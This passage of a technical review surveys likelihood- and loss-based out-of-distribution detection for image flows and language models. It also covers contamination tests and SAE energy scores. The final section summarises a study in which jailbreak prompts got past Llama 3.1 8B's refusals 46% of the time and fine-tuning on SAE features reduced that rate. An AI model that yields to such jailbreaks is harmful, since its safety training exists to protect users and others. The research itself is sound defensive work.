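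Their next objection is that, when the supports overlap, a wrong model can detect OOD data better than a perfect one. If $p$ is the ID density and $q$ is the OOD density, a model with density proportional to $p(x)/q(x)$ is wrong, but ranking by its density is the same as ranking by the likelihood ratio, which is optimal. To show the effect in practice, they took a pretrained Glow as the true distribution, generated 40,000 images from it, and trained a smaller Glow on them for only 50 epochs. On fresh samples from the pretrained Glow, the smaller model had a loss of 3.67 bits per dimension, compared with 3.45 for the true one. Yet it separated CelebA portraits from the samples with an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.96 for the true one. This consequence is odd, but it does not refute the typical-set account, because their own experiment shows that it can happen.

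The last objection concerns the typical set itself. Imagine 100 independent coin flips, each with a 75% chance of heads. The typical set contains the sequences with about 75 heads. It excludes the sequence of 100 heads, even though that sequence is $3^{25}$, or about 850 billion, times as probable as any single sequence with 75. Replacing one of the typical sequences with 100 heads gives a set of the same size with a higher total probability. If we call everything outside the typical set OOD because the set is small and has high probability, then the new set is a better choice, and the typical sequence we removed counts as OOD. The aims of OOD detection don't favour either set.

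Zhang and colleagues then have to explain why a model with such a large error generates good images. Their answer resembles Kamkari and colleagues' answer. Suppose the true distribution is uniform over a million possible inputs and there are 100 OOD inputs. A model that moves one ten-thousandth of its probability to the OOD inputs gives each of them slightly more probability than it gives any ID input. Its AUROC is 0, but its average loss on ID data is only 0.0001 nats higher than a perfect model's.

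For real images, the Glow losses given earlier allow a rough estimate of how likely the CIFAR-10 model is to generate a typical SVHN image. SVHN's house numbers have a loss 0.332 bits per dimension higher under the CIFAR-10 model than under a model trained on SVHN, or about 1,020 bits per image. They fill a volume of roughly 2 to the power of their entropy, which the SVHN model's loss approximates, and the CIFAR-10 model's density there is about 2 to the power of minus its loss. Multiplying the two gives a probability of about $2^{-1020}$, or $10^{-307}$. Moving that probability back to photographs would improve the held-out loss by too little to measure.

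The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. If Zhang and colleagues are right, the cause is estimation error, but that doesn't mean better models in the ordinary sense will repair the score. The maximum likelihood objective improves when a model puts more density at the training data, and removing $10^{-307}$ of probability from elsewhere improves it by practically nothing. Zhang and colleagues themselves conclude that good generation and a low held-out loss are not sufficient for detection.

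They also showed that existing networks can represent a better solution than the usual training finds. A PixelCNN++ trained on FashionMNIST in the usual way had an AUROC of 0.097 against MNIST. When they added a term that lowered the likelihood of MNIST digits, the AUROC rose to 1.000, and the average log-likelihood of held-out FashionMNIST images fell only from −1,550 to −1,562. As with the flows that Kirichenko and colleagues trained in this way, they had to know in advance which OOD images should get a low likelihood.

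Kamkari and colleagues accept that the supports are disjoint and that the model's density is wrong in some small region, but they reject the idea that the model fits badly overall. They show that a flow trained on FashionMNIST assigns a higher likelihood to MNIST digits than to its own samples. The flow is by definition a perfect model of its own samples, so an inversion does not require any misfit. This is a good argument against the claim that perfect models cannot invert, but it does not settle the case of real photographs, because a flow has positive density everywhere and the distribution of photographs may not.

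Le Lan and Dinh question whether photographs and house numbers are disjoint. They point out that adding even slight Gaussian noise to either dataset makes its density positive everywhere, but that density can still be extremely small. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of one brightness level out of 256, and the closest possible photograph to a house number differs from it by 20 levels in a typical pixel value. That distance alone adds about 200 nats per dimension to the house number's loss, while the differences between datasets in the Glow experiments were around one. The noise would make the loss very large instead of infinite, so a perfect model would still rank the images correctly.

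### Limits on every score

Part of the failure also affects scores other than the loss. Zhang and colleagues prove that no score beats chance against every possible OOD distribution, even if it uses exact knowledge of the ID distribution. The proof requires only that some set of score values has positive probability and that more than one input shares each value in the set.

The proof constructs an OOD distribution $Q$ that a given score $\phi$ cannot distinguish from the ID distribution $P$. The values $\phi(x)$ have the same distribution under $Q$ as under $P$, but among inputs that share a value, $Q$ makes some more common and others rarer than they are under $P$. A random input from $Q$ is therefore as likely to score above any threshold as one from $P$. The detection rate equals the false-alarm rate at every threshold, so the AUROC is 0.5.

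For example, let the ID distribution $P$ be a standard Gaussian in the plane, whose density depends only on the distance from the origin. Move each sample to the diagonal line $x_1 = x_2$, keeping its distance from the origin, to get the OOD data. Under a perfect model of $P$, the losses have the same distribution for both datasets, so the loss cannot detect the change. But a rule that checks whether $x_1 = x_2$ would catch every OOD input with practically no false alarms. So the loss can fail even when the model is perfect and the two distributions are perfectly distinguishable. OOD data can be perfectly distinguishable even in a region where the ID density is positive, if they occupy only a thin surface within it.

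The theorem shows that every score fails on some OOD distribution, but another score may well detect that distribution. This rules out a universal detector, but the loss may still be good enough for the shifts that occur in practice.

*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* extends the construction to two different OOD distributions, $Q_1$ and $Q_2$, whose scores both have the same distribution as the ID scores. A single score therefore cannot always identify the kind of shift. A milder version of this problem appeared in experiments with CIFAR-10 as ID data. Several detectors separated each OOD dataset well from the ID images, but the scores of the different OOD datasets overlapped heavily, so a classifier given only the score was much worse at telling which dataset an image came from. The proposed remedy is to record several statistics at several noise levels of a diffusion model.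 This should distinguish more kinds of shift, but the same proof still applies whenever different inputs can have the same list of statistics.

Learning theory places similar limits on OOD detection. A problem is learnable in the "probably approximately correct" sense if some algorithm, given enough examples, gets as close as desired to the lowest possible error for every distribution under consideration. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024) derives a necessary condition for the learnability of OOD detection and proves that it is not learnable in several settings.

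A small example shows how learning can fail. Let ID inputs be uniform between 0 and 1. Half of all inputs are OOD, and these are uniform on either the lowest tenth of the interval or the highest tenth. The best detector flags the tenth that contains the OOD inputs and has an error rate of 5%, but ID examples don't reveal which tenth that is. A detector that flags both has an error rate of 10% in either case, and no amount of ID data lets a detector reach 5% in both cases.

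Fang and colleagues add that some of the conditions behind their impossibility theorems may not hold in practice. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) shows that several of the negative results become positive if the number of examples needed is allowed to vary with the distribution.

Even with known distributions, overlap limits how well a detector can do. The total variation distance $V$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to the same set of inputs. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. A detector that flags a share $a$ of ID inputs can catch at most a share $a + V$ of OOD inputs, and never more than all of them. The area under this best possible curve gives

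$$\mathrm{AUROC} \;\le\; \int_0^{1-V}(a+V)\,da + V \;=\; \frac12 + V - \frac{V^2}{2}.$$

At $V = 0.5$, no score can exceed 0.875.

Reducing each input to its loss can lower $V$ but cannot raise it. Every set of loss values corresponds to the set of inputs whose losses fall within it, but most sets of inputs do not correspond to any set of loss values. A detector that uses only the loss can therefore pick out fewer sets of inputs. In the example with the diagonal line, $V$ is 1 for the inputs and 0 for their losses.

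This limit does not explain the failure on house numbers, however. People rarely confuse them with photographs of animals and vehicles, so $V$ is close to 1 for the images. The losses retain much of that difference. Reversing the sign of the flow's loss in Kamkari and colleagues' test would change its AUROC from 0.063 to 0.937, and by the bound this requires a $V$ of at least 0.64 between the two sets of losses. The usual rule fails because it treats high loss as the sign of an out-of-distribution image, while the house numbers usually have lower losses than the photographs.

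### Does better training help?

Montazeran and Köthe found that partly trained Glow models mostly detected OOD data as well as or better than the same models after 250 epochs. With SVHN as ID data and CIFAR-10 as OOD data, the AUROC for single images fell from 0.977 after 10 epochs to 0.924 after 250. If estimation error were why the score fails, one might expect detection to improve with training.

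For some dataset pairs, however, further training raised the AUROC. With small ImageNet pictures as ID data and SVHN as OOD data, it rose from 0.895 after 40 epochs to 0.999. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and ImageNet as OOD data, it rose from 0.589 after 100 epochs to 0.700. The early checkpoint also differs between datasets, and choosing the best of ten checkpoints by test results would bias the comparison towards partial training.

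More importantly, these scores are gradient norms, so they are weak evidence about the loss. In one comparison that does use the loss, CIFAR-10 against photographs of traffic signs, the AUROC fell from 0.631 after 50 epochs to 0.550 after full training. Montazeran and Köthe attribute the decline to growing overlap between the two histograms of losses, from 0.836 to 0.864. Overlap is $1 - V$, so by the bound, the highest possible AUROC fell from 0.651 to 0.627, less than a third of the actual decline. Most of the decline must come from changes in the order of the losses, probably because more traffic signs came to have lower losses than the CIFAR-10 images.

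This result counts against the view that further training will repair the score. It conflicts less with Zhang and colleagues' account than it first appears to, because their argument allows the held-out loss to improve while the density at OOD images gets worse. Similarly, the PixelCNN++ architecture predicts CIFAR images much better than Glow does, but its loss is no better in practice at detecting SVHN.

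By contrast, Järve and colleagues found that stronger density estimators mostly detected better on CIFAR features, and Ding and colleagues found that models of features with higher held-out likelihood were better detectors. The features stayed the same in these comparisons, so a change of coordinates cannot explain the gains. At least some of the error on features therefore comes from estimation, and ordinary model improvements reduce it. Moving from pixels to features changes the coordinates, but it also discards information and makes estimation easier, so its benefits don't show whether the problem is imperfect models or the choice of loss as the score.

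A decisive experiment needs a distribution whose exact probabilities are known. Zhang and colleagues used a pretrained Glow as the true distribution because its densities can be computed exactly, but a Glow has positive density at every image, so this choice assumes overlapping supports from the start. A program that composes pictures from a finite stock of textured parts would be more suitable. Its designer could calculate the probability of every picture, and the OOD data could be plain pictures that the program never draws. A perfect model would give those an infinite loss, so if a trained model gave them a lower loss than the program's own pictures, the cause would be estimation error.

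Researchers could then train increasingly large models on increasing numbers of these pictures and track the AUROC as the held-out loss approaches the known entropy. If the AUROC rose towards 1, better models would fix the score. If the inversion persisted when the held-out loss was almost at its minimum, estimation error would still be the cause, but maximum likelihood training would not fix it. Repeating the training with the same pictures in several brightness formats would show how much the coordinates affect what a model learns.

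A second version of the program could draw plain pictures very rarely, but choose from so few that each one is more probable than any single textured picture. A perfect model would then give the plain pictures lower loss than the textured ones, and better training would make the AUROC worse. Whether real photographs and house numbers resemble the first program or the second depends on whether their supports overlap, which Zhang and colleagues concede nobody can test.

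## Token loss as a familiarity score for text

The objection about coordinates mostly does not apply to text, because a language model assigns probabilities to discrete sequences of tokens instead of densities to points in a space. The problem of difficulty still applies, because some texts are easy for any language model to predict, even if its training data contained nothing like them.

### Perplexity

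Papers on text usually report the loss as perplexity, which is $e^{L}$, where $L$ is the average next-token loss in nats. A model that gives every token of a text a probability of 1/20 has a loss of about 3.0 nats per token and a perplexity of 20. Perplexity and average loss rank texts in the same order, so they have the same AUROC.

A text's length affects even its average loss per token. The first few tokens are harder to predict because they have little context. Suppose the first ten tokens of any text have a loss of 6 nats each and later ones have a loss of 3. A text of 10 tokens then has a total loss of 60 and an average of 6.0, while a text of 100 tokens has a total of 330 and an average of 3.3. The short text looks more familiar than the long one by total loss but less familiar by average loss.

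Stock phrases lower the loss wherever they occur, because the opening words of a copyright notice or a polite greeting nearly determine the rest. Repetition lowers it even more, since a language model can predict a repeated phrase by copying it from the context. Arora, Huang and He (2021) found in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* that repetition greatly raised the probability that language models gave to a text.

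For example, suppose an ordinary news sentence, of a kind common in the training data, has an average loss of 3.0 nats per token, which is a perplexity of about 20. Suppose also that a ten-token phrase from a field the training data never covered has a loss of 7 nats per token the first time it appears and 0.2 nats per token each time it recurs.

| Occurrences of the phrase | Average loss | Perplexity |
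|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0 | 1,097 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 37 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 12 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 2.4 |

From the third occurrence on, the unfamiliar text has a lower perplexity than the news sentence.

### Changes of style and changes of subject

Arora and colleagues compared two detectors on 14 pairs of English datasets. The first used the perplexity of GPT-2, a small language model, after fine-tuning on the ID texts. The second used the confidence of a classifier of similar size, built on RoBERTa and trained on the same texts with their labels.

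In two of the pairs, the OOD texts belonged to classes missing from the training data. Confidence did better than perplexity on both, with AUROCs of 78.9% against 60.2% on news topics and 88.8% against 75.4% on Wikipedia topics. In the other 12 pairs, the task stayed the same but the source or style changed, for example from film reviews to reviews of local businesses. Perplexity did better on 11 of these.

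A classifier's confidence depends mainly on the words that distinguish its classes, so a change of style hardly affects it. The loss counts every token equally, so it reflects a change of style throughout the text, but a new subject may change only a few words. If a new subject adds 2 nats to each of five tokens out of 100, the average loss rises by only 0.1 nats, which ordinary variation between texts can easily hide.

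The 12 style pairs are six pairs of datasets, each tested in both directions. The table gives the AUROC of perplexity as a percentage. SST-2 and IMDB contain film reviews, and Yelp contains reviews of businesses. SNLI, MNLI and RTE contain pairs of sentences for a logical inference task.

| Datasets A and B | ID data A, OOD data B | ID data B, OOD data A |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 and IMDB | 97.9 | 96.9 |
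| SST-2 and Yelp | 98.7 | 98.9 |
| IMDB and Yelp | 77.9 | 86.6 |
| SNLI and RTE | 94.6 | 81.2 |
| SNLI and MNLI | 96.7 | 75.7 |
| RTE and MNLI | 81.4 | 68.0 |

These results are some of the best evidence in any medium that loss measures familiarity. If the loss measured only a fixed difficulty, swapping the in-distribution and out-of-distribution datasets would reverse their ranking, and the two AUROCs in each row would add up to 100. They add up to between 149 and 198 here, compared with about 105 for Glow on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Differences in length cannot explain this either, because a bias that helps in one direction should hurt in the other. However, a fine-tuned model learns a dataset's formatting as well as its language, and formatting may account for some of the near-perfect scores.

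A high loss on these texts did not always mean the classifier would fail. The classifier trained on SST-2 labelled 94.4% of Yelp reviews correctly, slightly more than the 93.8% on SST-2 itself. Perplexity flagged the Yelp reviews as OOD almost without error, while confidence barely separated them from SST-2. As with blurred photographs, which score is better depends on whether the goal is to detect unfamiliar inputs or to predict mistakes.

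### The perplexity of a model's output

A summarizer or translator produces an output $y$ for each input $x$, which allows another kind of perplexity:

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log p_\theta(y_j \mid y_1,\dots,y_{j-1},\,x)\Big).$$

This is the perplexity of the text the model generated, not of the input. It is closer to a classifier's confidence than to a loss on $x$.

Ren and colleagues tested this score in 2022 on models of this kind and found it weak. They preferred to average a text's token embeddings, the vectors that the network computes for each token, and measure the Mahalanobis distance of the average from those of the training texts. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) describes that work and repeats the comparison. Ren and colleagues also noticed that a summarizer trained on BBC articles often responded to CNN articles with "All images are copyrighted". Such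 a stock sentence probably has a very low perplexity, so the score would rate these articles as very familiar even though the summaries are useless.

Hofmann and colleagues tested a summarizer trained on BBC articles against four other sources, and an English–French translator against eight. Their own method, AP-OOD, replaces the plain average of the embeddings with learned weighted averages, because two texts with different tokens can have the same plain average. The table gives mean values in per cent.

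| Score | Summarization AUROC | Summarization FPR95 | Translation AUROC | Translation FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output perplexity | 63.75 | 63.21 | 72.25 | 77.08 |
| Mahalanobis, output embeddings | 86.04 | 41.51 | 71.46 | 84.28 |
| Nearest neighbours, output embeddings | 88.49 | 38.98 | 74.39 | 81.10 |
| AP-OOD, output embeddings | 96.39 | 16.26 | 77.38 | 70.37 |
| AP-OOD, input embeddings | 98.91 | 4.67 | 74.81 | 75.25 |

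In summarization, perplexity did much worse than every embedding score. Its AUROC on news from CNN and the *Daily Mail* was 41.65%, so the summarizer tended to give its summaries of these articles a higher probability than its summaries of BBC articles.

The gap nearly closes in translation. Hofmann and colleagues state that perplexity beats every score on output embeddings except AP-OOD. It does on FPR95, but nearest neighbours has a higher mean AUROC. They attribute the difference between the tasks to how far the input determines the output. A sentence has few good translations, so a high perplexity suggests that something is wrong, whereas an article has so many good summaries that perplexity can be high even when the article is familiar. High perplexity on a familiar article is another example of the problem of difficulty, with the difficulty in the output.

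No score in the table does well on translation, and even the best FPR95 means that about 70% of OOD inputs pass as ID.

### Perplexity and phrase counts

For large language models, researchers often use the perplexity of an input as a proxy for how well the training data covered it. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) did so in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, a study of truthfulness probes, which are classifiers that predict from a model's activations whether a statement is true. They altered statements with typos, stray punctuation, odd word order and translation, and found that the probes became less accurate as average perplexity rose. They concluded that a model's representation of truth depends on how closely a statement resembles the training data.

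That conclusion holds only if perplexity reflects the training data. Haller and colleagues checked this with OLMo, whose training data are public. For each statement, they counted how often each sequence of six consecutive tokens occurs in Dolma, OLMo's corpus of three trillion tokens. The logarithm of the average count had a correlation of −0.69 with perplexity.

The correlation has 10 degrees of freedom, so it comes from only 12 data points, each the average for one version of a single dataset of simple statements. If the points are independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.91 to −0.19. The result supports the claim that the average perplexity of these statements tends to rise when an alteration makes their wording rarer in the training data. It does not show that the same is true of individual texts, because averaging removes the differences between statements within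 each version.

The check also doesn't separate familiarity from difficulty. A random typo makes a phrase both rarer and harder to predict, so either explanation would produce the same correlation. The phrase count also shares one of perplexity's weaknesses. Haller and colleagues average the counts before taking the logarithm, so one very common phrase can give a high value to a statement whose other phrases never occur in Dolma.

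### The base model as a reference

After a language model is fine-tuned on a particular kind of text, the base model can serve as the reference in a likelihood ratio. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) uses this ratio, whose logarithm is the fine-tuned model's total loss on a text minus the base model's. "In-distribution" here refers to the fine-tuning data, since the base model has trained on almost every kind of text.

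Bishop's uniform assumption fits text poorly, because nearly all random strings of characters are gibberish, while the OOD texts that a real system receives are mostly human language. The base model is a better reference because it has learned a distribution over human language. The fine-tuned model has the same architecture and started from the base model's weights, so the two should share most of their biases, as the work on images suggested a reference must. In the earlier example, both models would have an average loss of about 0.9 on ten occurrences of an unfamiliar phrase, so the difference between their losses would be close to zero. If fine-tuning had lowered the loss on the news sentence from 3.4 to 3.0, its difference would be −0.4 per token, and the sentence would correctly look more familiar than the repeated phrase.

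Zhang and colleagues tested the ratio with Llama 2 and Mistral, two families of open models from 2023. The table gives AUROCs for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The 20 Newsgroups dataset contains posts from online discussion groups. ROSTD, SNIPS and CLINC150 contain short user requests, with some types of request held out as OOD. In the last four rows, the model was fine-tuned only on legitimate messages.

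| ID data | OOD data | Raw likelihood | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | SST-2 | 0.008 | 1.000 |
| 20 Newsgroups | RTE | 0.063 | 1.000 |
| 20 Newsgroups | IMDB | 0.755 | 1.000 |
| ROSTD | Other requests | 0.960 | 0.994 |
| SNIPS | Other requests | 0.912 | 0.993 |
| CLINC150 | Other requests | 0.821 | 0.917 |
| Ling-Spam | Spam | 0.552 | 0.967 |
| Enron emails | Spam | 0.721 | 0.991 |
| SpamAssassin emails | Spam | 0.964 | 0.960 |
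| SMS messages | Spam | 0.960 | 0.866 |

The ratio is better in eight of the ten rows. Earlier researchers using GPT-2 had found it worse than another method, and Zhang and colleagues attribute their better results to larger models. On CLINC150, however, a detector that uses the labels of the 150 ID classes reached 0.982.

The near-zero values in the top rows come from differences in text length, a simpler cause than that of the similar-looking inversion on house numbers. Zhang and colleagues define likelihood over the whole text, without dividing by its length, and newsgroup posts are much longer than the sentences in SST-2 and RTE. A long post therefore has a higher total loss almost regardless of its content.

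Differences in length could also inflate the ratio's results on these pairs. Suppose fine-tuning lowers the loss by 0.2 nats per token on every text, ID or OOD, so the model has learned nothing specific to newsgroups. A 300-token post then has a ratio of −60 and a 20-token sentence has a ratio of −4, so the ratio separates them perfectly by length alone. The IMDB row is better evidence. The raw likelihood usually gave the film reviews a higher total loss than the posts, so the reviews were probably not much shorter, and the ratio still separated them perfectly.

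Zhang and colleagues attribute the two cases where raw likelihood did better to the type of text. Spammers misspell words on purpose to get past filters, and the SpamAssassin emails include technical headers. Neither the misspellings nor the headers resemble ordinary language, so the base model is a poor reference for these texts.

The ratio was also unreliable for detecting questions outside a specialised model's field. With a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on mathematics, the ratio for the question alone had AUROCs of 0.214 and 0.130 on two sets of general questions. Zhang and colleagues then had the model write an answer and computed the ratio for the answer given the question, which raised the AUROCs to 0.739 and 0.751. With a model fine-tuned on law, this version had AUROCs of only 0.392 and 0.131 on the same sets. The ratio for the answer without the question was the most consistent,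 with AUROCs of 0.638 and 0.614 for the mathematics model and 0.908 and 0.888 for the law model. But finding the right version required OOD questions, which a developer may not have.

### Texts of equal length

Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, measured how much differences in length contribute to OOD detection in language models. Saghir sorted ID and OOD texts into shared bins by token count, then drew equal numbers of each from every bin. In the spam data, the average spam message had 2.34 times as many tokens as the average legitimate one before matching, and about the same number afterwards.

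After this matching, one score's AUROC fell from 0.919 to 0.530 on spam and from 0.836 to 0.455 on jailbreaks (prompts meant to defeat a model's safety training), so most of its apparent success came from length. This score combines how widely a text's internal vectors spread around their average with how far they move between layers, rather than measuring token loss. Matching raised the AUROC of another score based on internal vectors from 0.528 to 0.805 on spam.

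Saghir reports only post-matching values for the token loss. The model is Qwen3-0.6B, and the nearest-neighbour score uses the distance between the text's average embedding and those of in-distribution texts.

| OOD texts | Token loss | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic chat messages | 0.591 | 0.336 |
| Jailbreaks | 0.760 | 0.684 |
| Hate speech | 0.556 | 0.530 |
| Spam | 0.298 | 0.925 |
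| Sports news (ID: world news) | 0.539 | 0.924 |

At equal length, spam has a lower loss than legitimate messages. This is plausible because advertising relies on stock phrases, while private messages are full of names and abbreviations. But the result is weak evidence about familiarity with training data, because Saghir did not fine-tune the model on the ID texts. The model's loss therefore did not depend on which texts counted as ID, while the nearest-neighbour score did.

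The spam result casts doubt on one of Zhang and colleagues' figures. Their SMS test uses the same collection of messages, and the raw likelihood has an AUROC of 0.960 there, its clearest advantage over the ratio. If spam messages are 2.34 times as long as legitimate ones, their total loss is higher unless their loss per token is less than 43% of that of legitimate messages. That advantage may therefore come more from message length than from misspelled words.

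Few of the other results on text controlled for length. Arora and colleagues found that the probability of a whole text was very sensitive to length, so they used the average per token. Averaging does not remove the effect of missing context at the start of short texts, but that effect does not easily explain their good results in both directions. Hofmann and colleagues' output perplexity is also an average per token. The clearest example of controlling for length is the earlier DNA test by Ren and colleagues, in which every fragment had 250 letters. Subtracting the background model's loss still improved detection there, so a ratio can help even when all inputs have the same length.

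Matching text lengths does not guarantee a correct ranking either. Saghir's main score measures how far nine features of a text's internal vectors lie from the ID mean. On new hate-speech examples of matched length, its AUROC was 0.444, but a linear classifier trained on labelled examples reached 0.644 with the same features. A group's average squared distance from the ID mean is the sum of a shift term, for how far the group's own mean has moved, and a spread term. For hate speech, the shift term was 0.38 higher than for ID texts and the spread term was 2.08 lower, so the OOD texts were closer on average. SVHN images are similarly concentrated within the distribution of CIFAR-10 photographs. A distance score can therefore rate OOD inputs as more familiar than ID inputs for the same reason a loss can.

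### Membership in the training set

Researchers also use token loss to test whether a specific text was in the training data. They usually do this to find contamination, where a model has trained on the questions of a benchmark later used to evaluate it.

Sela (2026), in *No Memorization, No Detection*, deliberately contaminated small models, the largest of which was Pythia-410M, with 410 million parameters. Sela fine-tuned it for three epochs on 300 school mathematics problems plus one, five or ten copies of each of another 100, then tried to distinguish those 100 from 100 problems in the same dataset that were left out of the fine-tuning. Sela trained all the parameters of some models and used LoRA for others, which trains small added matrices without changing the original weights. The table shows how often a perplexity threshold classified a problem correctly.

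| Parameters trained | One copy | Five copies | Ten copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.19% (LoRA, rank 8) | 58% | 63% | 78% |
| 5.9% (LoRA, rank 256) | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Perplexity can evidently show whether a text was in the training data when the model has enough trainable parameters or has seen the text often enough. An alternative test, which samples 50 answers and checks whether they are nearly identical, did much worse. It did no better than chance throughout the top row, because the model had learned from the contaminated problems without memorising their answers word for word.

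The 58% in the top row is weaker evidence than it looks, because Sela chose the best threshold for each set of results. With 100 problems in each group, the best threshold on pure noise would average about 54% accuracy and would reach almost 59% one time in twenty. Also, the model trained on each problem three times even in the "one copy" case. A text that occurs once among Dolma's three trillion tokens probably has a much weaker effect on the model, so these results do not show that perplexity could detect single documents from a large model's original training data.

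Perplexity may still work for OOD detection even if it fails as a membership test. The contaminated and clean problems come from the same distribution, and a model that generalises well should have about the same loss on both. Suppose the average loss is 3.0 nats on both training texts and new ID texts and 5.0 on OOD texts, and the losses in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5. The AUROC is then 0.5 for detecting membership and 0.998 for detecting OOD texts.

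A membership test can also mislead in the opposite way, by succeeding only because it detects a change in distribution. If the training texts are news articles from one year and the comparison texts are from a later year, new names and events will raise the loss on the later articles even if the model has memorised nothing. Sela avoided this by splitting a single dataset at random, so a difference in loss there is evidence that the model was trained on those particular problems.

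## Reconstruction loss on a model's internal activations

At every layer, a language model computes a vector, called an activation, for each token. Researchers can train a second model on the activations of the language model they are studying (the subject model) and use the second model's loss as a familiarity score. If the second model has learned what activations look like on familiar text, a high loss should mean that the subject model is in a state it rarely reached during training. Järve et al. and Ding et al. did something similar with density models on image features. For language models, the second model is often a sparse autoencoder (SAE).

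### The loss of a sparse autoencoder

An SAE describes each activation $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = Dz.$$

The columns of $D$ are the directions. The numbers in $z$, called the code, say how strongly each direction contributes, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each entry of the code is a feature, and a feature is active if its value is above zero. The dictionary is larger than the activation, often eight or sixteen times, so the SAE could rebuild its input easily if it used every feature. A penalty on the code discourages this:

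$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - Dz\|^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1.$$

The squared distance is the reconstruction error, and the penalty is $\lambda$ times the sum of the feature strengths. Researchers mostly use SAEs to interpret models, because many features respond to a recognisable concept.

Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, use them to detect OOD text. They expect an unfamiliar text to produce activations that the SAE rebuilds badly, that need many features, or both. Their "energy score" combines the two:

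$$F(x) = \frac{\|x - Dz\|^2}{s} + \sum_i z_i \log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}.$$

Here $s$ is the median reconstruction error on the SAE's training data, and $p_i$ is the share of training activations on which feature $i$ is active. This is a reweighted version of the SAE's own loss. No feature strength is negative, so the training penalty is just $\lambda\sum_i z_i$. Multiplying the energy by $s$ gives

$$s\,F(x) = \|x - Dz\|^2 + \sum_i w_i z_i, \qquad w_i = s\log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i},$$

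which is the training loss with a separate penalty $w_i$ for each feature in place of the single $\lambda$. The factor $\log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$ is 6.9 for a feature that is active once in a thousand activations and 2.2 for one active once in ten. It is negative for a feature that is active more than half the time, so very common features lower the score.

The weights also connect the score to likelihood. If each feature were either on or off, independently of the others, the sum in $F$ would be the negative log-probability of the pattern of active features, up to a constant. But real features vary in strength, and one feature at strength 10 adds as much to the sum as ten equally rare features at strength 1.

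### Typos in children's stories

Suresh and colleagues trained a small language model because it is hard to find text that is certainly OOD for a large one. The model has 25 million parameters and the same design as GPT-2. They trained it on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4 that should contain no typos, and trained an SAE for each of its eight layers on the same stories. They then put a typo in a chosen share of the words by swapping two neighbouring letters, replacing a letter with one next to it on the keyboard, or changing the capitalisation. Each token is one character and the typos don't change a word's length, so the corrupted text has as many tokens as the original.

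The number of different features active over a text rose almost in proportion to the number of typos, and in layer 6 it was nearly 30% higher when every word had a typo. The average energy was 527.9 on clean text, 568.7 with typos in half the words, 558.0 on modern poetry, and 600.4 on Shakespeare. SAEs trained from three other random starting points gave nearly the same results, although such SAEs learn different individual features.

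For detection, Suresh and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each of three scores. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Score | Typos in 20% of words | Typos in 80% of words |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.815 | 0.999 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.762 | 0.982 |
| Entropy | 0.573 | 0.784 |

With typos in 80% of words, a threshold two standard deviations above the ID mean accepted 97.7% of clean samples and caught 99.8% of the corrupted ones. The comparison leaves out the subject model's own token loss. Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is before the next character appears, so it doesn't depend on whether that character is a typo. Token loss depends on the probability the model gave to the character that appeared, and a model that has never trained on typos should give most of them a very low probability. Token loss might therefore detect typos at least as well as the energy score, without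 a second model.

Suresh and colleagues also give no detection figure for reconstruction error alone. They report that the error was higher on Shakespeare and poetry, but every AUROC and accuracy they publish uses the energy score or a count of features. If they computed the energy with their published formula, the reconstruction error hardly affects it. Dividing by the median makes the error term about 1 for a typical activation, while the average energy on clean stories is 527.9. Typos in half the words raised the energy by 41, and the error would have to average about 42 times the median to produce that rise alone. They say their normalisation puts both terms on a similar scale, which is hard to reconcile with these values unless their code scales the error differently. Under the published formula, the results are evidence about rare and numerous features but provide almost none about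 reconstruction error.

Another experiment gives some support to the idea that the score measures familiarity. Suresh and colleagues sorted texts with typos by energy and fine-tuned the small model on one tenth of them at a time. If high-energy texts are less familiar, training on them should improve the model more. Training on the tenth with the highest energy gave a final loss 2.9% lower than training on the tenth with the lowest. Sorting by Mahalanobis distance gave a difference of 1.6%, and sorting by entropy gave 0.1%.

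### Llama and jailbreaks

Suresh and colleagues repeated the typo tests on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from 2024, using an SAE that the company Goodfire had trained on the model's layer 19. The average energy of the TinyStories samples rose from 771.8 to 858.9 when 80% of the words had typos, but the energies of clean and corrupted texts overlapped more than in the small model. Suresh and colleagues attribute this to Llama's training data, which probably contain many typos. Fine-tuning on high-energy texts brought only minimal gains.

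Typos in 5% of the words lowered Llama's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, from 66.7% to 51.0%. The number of active features rose with the typo rate, by up to 10.2% on a version of the exam designed to avoid contamination. Part of that increase may come from longer token sequences rather than unfamiliar states. Llama reads multi-character tokens, and a misspelled word usually splits into more of them than a correct one. If the count covers all the features active anywhere in a text, as it did for the small model, a text with more tokens will tend to have more active features. Suresh and colleagues chose single characters for the small model to avoid this problem. Saghir's length-matched tests showed how much text length can contribute to a score's apparent success.

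The jailbreak test avoids the problem because it uses only the last token of each prompt. Llama answered 46% of 9,938 jailbreak prompts and refused the rest. The successful prompts activated more features on average, which Suresh and colleagues interpret as a sign that these prompts are OOD. A detector using only the number of extra features separated the two groups with 67.8% accuracy. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama so that successful prompts produced features similar to those of refused prompts. The success rate on new prompts fell to 7%, and Llama's MMLU score barely changed.

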